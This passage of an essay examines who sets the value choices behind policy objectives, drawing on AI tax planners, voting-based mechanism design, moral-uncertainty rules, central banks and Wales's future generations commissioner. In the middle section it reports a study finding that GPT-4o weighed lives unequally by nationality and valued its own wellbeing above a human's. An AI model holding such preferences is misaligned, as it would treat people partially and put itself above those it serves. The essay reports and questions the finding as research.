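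The planner learned how to tax, but the researchers chose its objective, which was equality multiplied by total income. An equality of 0.6 with a total income of 1,000 scores 600, and so does an equality of 0.5 with an income of 1,200. Someone who cares more about equality would reject that trade-off. The researchers based their measure of equality on the Gini coefficient, which has weights of its own.

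Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used people's votes to define the goal. Players received unequal amounts of money and chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew and was then shared out. The researchers trained a system to find the sharing rule that would win the most votes. Its rule partly made up for the unequal start and gave little to players who contributed little. When people played for real money, this rule was more popular than rules designed by other players and several standard alternatives.

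This is good evidence that learning can find a policy people like better than the ones they would have designed. But the researchers decided in advance that each player had one vote, that a majority was enough, and that people would vote after a short game. In each group of four, one player usually started with more money than the others, so most players stood to gain from a rule that favoured equality. If three of the four had started rich, the same training might have produced a rule much less generous to the poor.

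Language models have since made both designs more realistic. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues simulated up to a hundred workers with profiles based on American census data, and a language model proposed the tax rates. Its rates produced higher total welfare than Saez's formula, but the researchers again wrote the welfare function. Letting the workers vote periodically raised welfare further.

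The closest successor to Koster and colleagues' work is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It takes the opinions of a small group, drafts many joint statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and selects one using a voting rule called the Schulze method. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. If one option beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, the Schulze method picks it. For the town's five raters it would pick A, while the Borda count picks B.

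### When nobody states an objective

An official could also ask a language model to keep the town stable without specifying the settings. The model would have to fill them in from whatever it learned in training. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what language models value. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing on a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias towards the first option.

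The larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, preferences were cyclic in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, so a single utility function described their choices fairly well. This function was not impartial. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

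They also asked GPT-4o to choose between smaller sums of money sooner and larger sums later. Its choices followed a *hyperbolic* curve, in which the weight of a delayed reward falls quickly at first and then slowly. Someone who discounts like this can reverse their plans merely because time passes. Suppose a reward t months away has a weight of 1/(1 + 0.25t). A year in advance, 120 after thirteen months counts as about 28 and 100 after twelve months as only 25, so they plan to wait for the 120. Once the twelve months have passed, they can have 100 immediately, while 120 in a month counts as only 96, so they take the 100.

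The estimates for lives need particular caution. The prompt accepted only "A" or "B", so a model could not answer that two outcomes were equally good. Mazeika and colleagues also derived the rates from fitted curves in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. If a model's choices depend only weakly on the number of lives, even a slight preference for one country produces an extreme rate. For example, a preference of 0.5 units of utility implies a rate of 1.6 to 1 if utility rises by ln N for N lives, but 12 to 1 if it rises by only 0.2 × ln N.

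Other researchers doubt that such answers reveal stable values. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the preferences of leading language models changed considerably with the format of the questions. The consistency that Mazeika and colleagues measured may therefore hold only within a single question format. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so its rates may not apply to newer models.

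Both findings are a problem for an official who leaves the objective unstated. If the model's values are stable, the official has adopted an exchange rate between lives that nobody chose or approved. If they shift with the wording, the advice may depend on how the official phrased the request. Mazeika and colleagues suggest training models to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly instead, and report that this reduced political bias in their test. They simulated the assembly, and had to decide which country's citizens it would represent.

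### What learning changes

Learning from people improves the choice of values when designers would otherwise guess what people want. A designer might wrongly assume that casual workers want the industry to stay open, and the workers' rankings would correct this. People's rankings also rule out closing the industry at once, since nobody prefers that to closing it in stages. These conclusions depend mostly on facts about what people want, and the only value judgement they need is the Pareto condition.

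Learning from people shifts the choice between A and B to the designers' decisions about which options to include, how to clean the data and which voting rule to use. The five rankings are facts, but they can support either recommendation, depending on those decisions. Premise 3 therefore holds in a narrower form. Facts about preferences can determine the settings only together with a rule for pooling those preferences, and facts do not determine that rule. Learning also adopts people's preferences as they are, so a system that learned perfectly from the contented citizens of Huxley's World State would keep giving them soma.

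Still, choosing a pooling rule can be better than choosing a policy. A company that settles on the Borda count before seeing any rankings does not know whether the rule will help permanent or casual workers, so it can hardly intend to favour either. This neutrality of aim is harder to achieve when someone picks a time horizon for a particular town and already knows who will win. The company loses the advantage if it sees the recommendation before deciding whether to keep the near copy of A in the data.

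## Ways to narrow, delegate or expose the value choice

A company still chooses a pooling rule even if it does so before seeing any rankings. The invented town's council could instead look for a recommendation that stays the same whichever settings it chooses.

### A policy that wins under every setting

One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well under every setting being considered and better under at least one. Over 30 years, Close dominates Keep whatever weights the council gives the two groups. Permanent workers' incomes change by a total of 40 under Close and 50 under Keep, while casual workers' incomes change by 0 under Close and 100 under Keep. Both groups have steadier incomes under Close, so councillors who disagree about how much casual workers matter can all vote for it. Close also dominates Keep if the council counts only falls in income.

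In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), Amartya Sen recommended this approach for measuring inequality. He suggested ranking one distribution above another only when all the measures under consideration agree, and leaving other pairs unranked. This reply comes closest to refuting the argument against neutrality, because a system that recommends only dominant policies stays within the cases where premise 2 fails and all defensible settings agree.

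But someone has to decide which settings to consider. Over 20 years, permanent workers are steadier under Keep and casual workers under Close, so neither policy dominates. A councillor who wants to close the industry can therefore gain a lot by persuading the others that a 20-year horizon is indefensible. Even over 30 years, permanent workers become steadier under Keep if the council discounts later changes by more than about 2% a year, because the halving of their incomes is so far away. Allowing more settings means fewer people can complain that the council ignored their view, but it also makes it less likely that any policy will dominate.

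When no policy dominates, the council has no recommendation, but the town still gets one of the two policies by default, and either default favours one of the groups. If the town already subsidises the industry, the subsidy continues and permanent workers get the policy that suits them for the next twenty years. The council could instead pass a law that ends the subsidy unless councillors renew it, and a deadlock would then lead to closure.

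### The weight at which the answer changes

The council can also ask how far a setting would have to move before the recommendation changes. Economists call this point a *switching value*, and the *Green Book*, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, tells officials to look for it.

Let w be the weight on casual workers' incomes and 1 − w the weight on permanent workers' incomes. Over 20 years, Keep scores 60w, because only casual workers' incomes change, and Close scores 40(1 − w), because only permanent workers' incomes do. The lower score wins, so Keep is the more stable policy if

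60w < 40(1 − w), which means 100w < 40, or w < 0.4.

The council used the population share, 0.2, which is well below the switching value. Councillors who would choose 0.1, 0.2 or 0.35 can all support Keep over this horizon without settling their disagreement.

Casual workers make up a fifth of the population, so a weight of 0.4 counts each of them about 2.7 times as much as a permanent worker. The formula the American government adopted in 2023 to give poorer people more weight would count each casual worker about 2.6 times as much, because casual workers earn half the median income. Keep would then win very narrowly. Raising the formula's exponent from 1.4 to 1.5 would make Close the winner, so a council using this formula could not treat the exponent as a technical detail.

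A switching value for one setting depends on all the others.

| Horizon and discount rate | Keep wins if casual workers' weight is below |
|---|---|
| 20 years, 0% | 0.40 |
| 30 years, 0% | Keep never wins |
| 30 years, 4% | 0.09 |
| 30 years, 7% | 0.20 |
| 30 years, 10% | 0.27 |

An official who reported only the first row would make Keep look safer than it is. The table still makes the disagreement much smaller, because councillors need only decide whether they are above or below a number, although they can't use the table to determine which side is right.

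### Maps for people with different values

A table like this does on a small scale what Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch want large scientific assessments of environmental policy to do. In *Cartography of pathways* (2015), they argue that researchers should act as mapmakers and politicians as navigators. Researchers work out several routes based on opposing political views, trace the consequences of each, and state the value judgements and uncertainties behind them. The public then debates the routes and politicians choose one. After the policy has taken effect, researchers check what it did.

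Edenhofer and Kowarsch argue that people often learn what they want only when they see what it would take to get it. So they disagree with Weber that politicians can fix the goals first and leave experts to find the means. In their hypothetical example, a government uses carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy to try to keep global warming below 2°C at the lowest cost.

1. The cheapest way to meet the target turns out to need a lot of energy from crops.
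2. Growing those crops changes how people use land, which releases greenhouse gases and may raise food prices.
3. Food security, which nobody had listed as a goal, now has to join the list.
4. The government weighs its goals again, and may even revise the 2°C target.

A stability metric could go through the same process. A council that saw its metric rank Keep higher might realise that it had never meant to leave casual workers with such large swings in income.

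Maps can also reveal actions that people with different values support for their own reasons, such as "Close over 30 years". But Edenhofer and Kowarsch expect many conflicts to remain, and say that weighing the goals against each other still requires a social welfare function and fair democratic procedures.

They acknowledge that choosing which routes to draw is itself a form of power. They want politicians and other affected groups to help choose. This reduces the risk that researchers will omit views they dislike, but it gives influence to whoever is invited. Their main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) working group on cutting emissions, which Edenhofer co-chaired. Its 2014 report compared several levels of ambition instead of recommending one. Governments approve the summary of such reports line by line, and in 2014 they removed figures that grouped countries'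 emissions by income. Politicians can therefore influence what appears on the map as well as which route to take.

### Acting on several moral views at once

A council that has seen the whole map may still be unsure which moral view is right, and philosophers have proposed rules for acting under this *moral uncertainty*. The appeal of these rules is that an official who is 51% convinced of one view shouldn't act as if the other were worthless.

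The best-known rule is to maximise *expected value across moral theories*, which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) for cases where value can be compared across the theories. The decision-maker gives each theory a probability, weights each option's value under each theory by that theory's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. *Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 for uncertainty about facts, needs no probabilities. An option's regret under a theory is how much worse it does than the best option under that theory, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

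Suppose the council is unsure whether it is morally responsible for only the next 20 years or for the next 30. It gives each view a probability of 50% and uses the population weights. Income changes three times in the 20-year period and five times in the 30-year period, so the council could compare either the total scores or the average score per change.

| | Keep | Close | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
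| Total, 20 years | 12 | 32 | Keep |
| Total, 30 years | 60 | 32 | Close |
| Expected total | 36 | 32 | Close |
| Largest regret, totals | 28 | 20 | Close |
| Expected average | 8.0 | 8.5 | Keep |
| Largest regret, averages | 5.6 | 6.7 | Keep |

Switching from totals to averages reverses the results of both rules, although neither view's ranking has changed. The council needs a common unit for comparing the two views, and neither view provides one. Comparing moral theories therefore raises the same problem as comparing people's utilities in Harsanyi's theorem.

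The option that minimax regret selects can also change when someone adds another option, even if the new one isn't selected. Suppose a bigger subsidy would score 2 over 20 years and 70 over 30 years. Using totals, the largest regret is now 28 for Keep, 30 for Close and 38 for the bigger subsidy, so Keep replaces Close as the winner.

Under expected value, a theory on which almost everything depends on the distant future can dominate the calculation even if the council gives it a probability of only 1%. Nick Bostrom suggested the *moral parliament* in 2009 partly to prevent this. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. Delegates with 1% of the seats have little influence on most questions, but they can trade their votes for support on the issue that matters most to them. If the 20-year view had 60% of the seats, though, its delegates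 could win every vote. Bostrom therefore wanted delegates to act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, which gives a majority a reason to compromise. The delegates might then agree to close the industry but compensate permanent workers during the early years.

| Rule | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|
| Expected value | a probability for each theory, and a common unit |
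| Minimax regret | a list of theories, a list of options, and a common unit |
| Moral parliament | seats for each theory, an agenda, and a fallback if talks fail |

Each of these inputs can favour someone. If the fallback is the present subsidy, the delegates who prefer Keep can get their way by refusing to bargain. The probabilities also reflect someone's judgement, and a company that built its own into an AI system would give its moral opinions more influence than its users'. A council could also be uncertain about which rule to follow, and a rule for settling that would need its own inputs. The rules can make a decision more cautious and consistent, but someone still has to supply the moral views they combine.

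### Setting the goal and choosing the means

If someone has to make the value choice, it should probably be someone with the authority to do so. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of independence. A bank with *goal independence* decides what to aim for, such as whether steady prices matter more than steady output. A bank with *instrument independence* decides how to reach its goal, for example by setting interest rates. Debelle and Fischer wanted central banks to have instrument independence but not goal independence.

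New Zealand came closest to this at the time. Its central bank had a contract with the government that specified its inflation target, but chose its own methods. The Federal Reserve's mandate was so vague that the Fed also had considerable freedom over its goals. The ECB has more of this freedom than the phrase "price stability" suggests, because the treaties name that goal but the ECB's Governing Council chose the 2% inflation target.

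There is a strong practical case for having elected politicians set a central bank's goals and leaving the bank to pursue them. The politicians make the value judgement in public, and the bank does not need to win elections. If people change their minds, they can change the goals without replacing the experts. New Zealand's parliament added employment to its central bank's goals in 2018 and removed it in 2023, after a change of government.

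However, goals and instruments are hard to separate. Debelle and Fischer themselves point out that every central bank has to decide how fast to bring inflation down after a shock, and that doing it faster reduces output more. In 1991 Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, could have raised interest rates to about 15% and prevented some of the inflation that followed, but it chose a slower course. A 2% inflation target does not determine the speed. To choose it, the bank needs something like λ, the weight on output in its loss function, and if the government has not supplied one, the bank has to use its own.

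Debelle and Fischer feared that central banks isolated from politics would give too little weight to output. They compared how much output countries lost while reducing inflation. In the early 1980s, the United States lost about 1.8% of a year's GDP for each percentage point by which inflation fell. Germany, whose central bank was more independent and had a stronger reputation for fighting inflation, lost about 3.6%. A comparison of two countries with different labour markets cannot prove that their fear was justified, and they also found no sign across industrialised countries that greater independence made output less steady. If independence really has no such effect, giving the bank more of the choice does little harm. Debelle and Fischer still believed that even the best-run banks face a trade-off, and concluded that those banks should be accountable to elected politicians for how they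 handle it.

### Interviews with politicians

Governments rarely state a number like λ, but the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch thought experts could help them find it. His *Cooperation Between Politicians and Econometricians on the Formalization of Political Preferences* (1971) describes a method he had developed partly through conversations with leaders such as Nehru and Nasser. The expert guesses what a politician or party wants, refines the guess through interviews, and uses a computer to find the best policy under the resulting formula. If the politicians dislike that policy, the expert adjusts the formula and tries again.

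In the interviews, the expert asks the politician to choose between two packages. Suppose one has 10,000 people unemployed and growth of 2%, and the other has 23,000 unemployed and growth of 6%. If the politician picks the first, the expert raises its unemployment to 16,500, halfway between the two figures, and asks again. Each later question halves the remaining gap, until the politician has no preference. If that happens at 19,000, the politician would accept 4,000 more unemployed people in return for four percentage points of growth, or 1,000 per point. Frisch told people to choose as if Santa Claus were offering the packages, without thinking about which policies could produce them.

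In October 1970 Frisch tried the method on a senior official in Norway's finance ministry. The official listed 17 things he cared about, and they used five: unemployment, growth, regional inequality, consumer prices and the trade balance. His answers implied that he would give up a percentage point of growth to improve the trade balance by only 123 million kroner. Frisch explained that the packages in question contained a very large trade deficit, which had alarmed the official. A formula with one fixed trade-off rate would therefore misrepresent him when the deficit was smaller. The answers were otherwise fairly consistent. One trade-off rate was 0.675 when Frisch asked about it directly and 0.723 when he calculated it from two others.

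Frisch wanted each party to admit publicly what its attitudes implied, and he wanted parliament to spend most of its time debating a shared formula instead of individual measures. That would bring value choices into the open. But he also thought an expert could obtain the information "perhaps without the politicians even being aware of it", and politicians who don't know what the questions are for would find it hard to object to the result.

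The method also leaves out most of the people the policy affects. Frisch sought the preferences of whoever actually held power, which he said could be a parliament or a junta. Only five of the official's 17 concerns remained when the interview began, and the packages covered only the following year. Anyone affected after that had to rely on the official to consider them.

### Speaking for people who are not yet born

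Some countries have appointed officials to consider the interests of future generations. Wales has gone furthest, with its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. The Act requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising the ability of later generations to meet theirs, sets seven national goals, and creates a commissioner to advise those bodies and review their work.

The best-known case is a plan for a six-lane motorway across the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland near Newport. The inspector at a public inquiry concluded that the road was in the public interest and that opponents had overstated the environmental objections. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in June 2019, citing irreversible damage to wildlife. Price reports in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* that the government had already spent over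 £100 million on the project. The present commissioner, Derek Walker, gives the Act some of the credit for the decision, but a first minister who cared about wetlands might have made the same decision without it. People who want the road can also claim to speak for future generations, who will need jobs and transport, and nobody can ask those generations which they would prefer.

The wider evidence is mixed. In March 2026, the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, published *Fit for the Future?*, a review of the Act's first ten years. It found good practice in places but little change to the system as a whole. Several witnesses said it is difficult to prove that the Act caused any particular decision. Of the nearly 350 members of the public who took part in the committee's discussions, most knew little about the Act and many felt that public bodies ignored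 their views. The government's assessment is more positive. In a written answer in the Senedd (2026), a minister called the commissioner's work a leading factor in a 2023 law on socially responsible procurement.

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales reports in *Cymru Can* (2026), a briefing for the new government, that public bodies have adopted 22% of the 50 recommendations he made in 2025 and accepted a further 30%. He also acknowledges that many of the national goals are off track. These figures are evidence that public bodies respond to the commissioner, but not that people in 2050 will be better off as a result.

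Walker's powers as commissioner are modest. The strongest is a formal review, which leads to recommendations. He announced a review of energy policy in July 2026 (Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet*). One witness told the committee that his office has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. The government appoints and funds the commissioner, who is supposed to criticise it. The committee wants the government to consider changing the Act so that the Senedd takes over both the appointment and the funding, and the commissioner can start legal challenges. Walker remains in office until 2030, and the governing party, Plaid Cymru, has promised to review the Act.

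Giving such an office more power can also shorten its life. In 2001 Israel created a commissioner for future generations, who could demand time to comment on bills. Parliament did not replace him when his term ended in 2006. Hungary's commissioner, appointed in 2008, could investigate complaints and intervene in court cases, but lost his separate office in a reform that took effect in 2012. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show how easily parliaments can end or weaken an office that represents future generations.

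A spokesman for future people also has to decide what they want. The *Caerphilly Observer* reports that Mick Antoniw, a former legal adviser to the Welsh government, told the committee that the Act began as a sustainability bill "until no one could actually define what they meant by sustainability". He thinks "future generations" may be just as vague. The Act ensures somebody asks about future people, but leaves the commissioner and ministers to decide how much those people's interests should count.

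### Leaving room to change the goal

A government can try to leave later people able to choose instead of guessing what they will want. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher formalised this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), showing that when a decision cannot be undone and more information is coming, waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected benefits leaves out.

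Suppose a road across a wetland is worth 100, and future generations are equally likely to value the wetland at 40 or 140. The wetland's average value is 90, so the government should build the road if it has to decide now. But suppose it can wait until it knows how they value the wetland, and the delay would reduce the road's value by 10. It would then keep the wetland if they value it at 140 and build the road if they value it at 40. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 140 + 0.5 × 90 = 115 on average, which is 15 more than building at once.

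People who disagree about wetlands can all find this reasonable. It also suits a stability target, since a council unsure of its time horizon has a reason to avoid policies it could not reverse. In the town, that may favour Keep, because the council can close the industry later but would struggle to reopen it.

Waiting also has disadvantages, and they fall on particular people. Casual workers put up with large swings in income for as long as the council keeps its options open. Sometimes acting and waiting both have irreversible effects. A power station built too early may waste money that nobody can recover, while carbon dioxide emitted during a delay stays in the atmosphere for centuries. The government then has to decide which options are worth keeping. Researchers who wanted AI agents to keep as many states of the world as possible within reach had the same difficulty.

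Some options are also better closed off. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution should expire after 19 years. By contrast, Germany's constitution, adopted in 1949 after the Nazi dictatorship, bars any amendment that would abandon the protection of human dignity. A system that kept every option open for later generations would let them restore slavery. Most people would rightly want to rule that out, but doing so fixes a value for people who have not been consulted.

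### Open choices and hidden ones

Every reply so far leaves somebody with a value choice to make. Defenders of these replies can say that this matters less if the choice is *declared*, *contestable* and *revisable*, so that people can see it, argue against it and change it. Norman Daniels and James Sabin made a similar case about rationing health care in *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002). They argued that people will not agree on which patients should come first, but can accept a decision as legitimate if the reasons are public and relevant, patients can appeal, and someone enforces these conditions.

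If the council publishes its weight of 0.2, its 20-year horizon and the switching value of 0.4, a casual worker can work out how the council reached its decision and ask why each casual worker counts no more than a permanent one. If the council reports only that Keep is "the more stable policy", the worker does not know there is anything to ask. Publishing these settings also makes it harder for officials to change one quietly because they dislike the result.

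But publishing the weight does not change the scores, so Keep still wins and the casual worker's income still swings between 40 and 60. The council's defenders therefore accept that facts and logic did not determine the weight and that the choice favoured some people. They have not shown that the council was neutral, and have changed the question to whether it has the right to decide.

Changing the question is reasonable because people who call a system biased often object both that it favours others and that they had no say. An open procedure can address the second objection even if the system still favours others. For example, a voter who loses a fair election won't get a neutral government, but does have a reason to accept the result and try again.

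This reason is only as strong as the losers' chance to take part. The segregation laws of the American South were public, and legislatures could revise them, but those states kept most black citizens from voting. A public loss function can also be closed to challenge in practice if only a few specialists understand what λ does. Even a well-run procedure in the town would exclude a child born in its twenty-first year, who under Keep might grow up in a household whose income had just halved.
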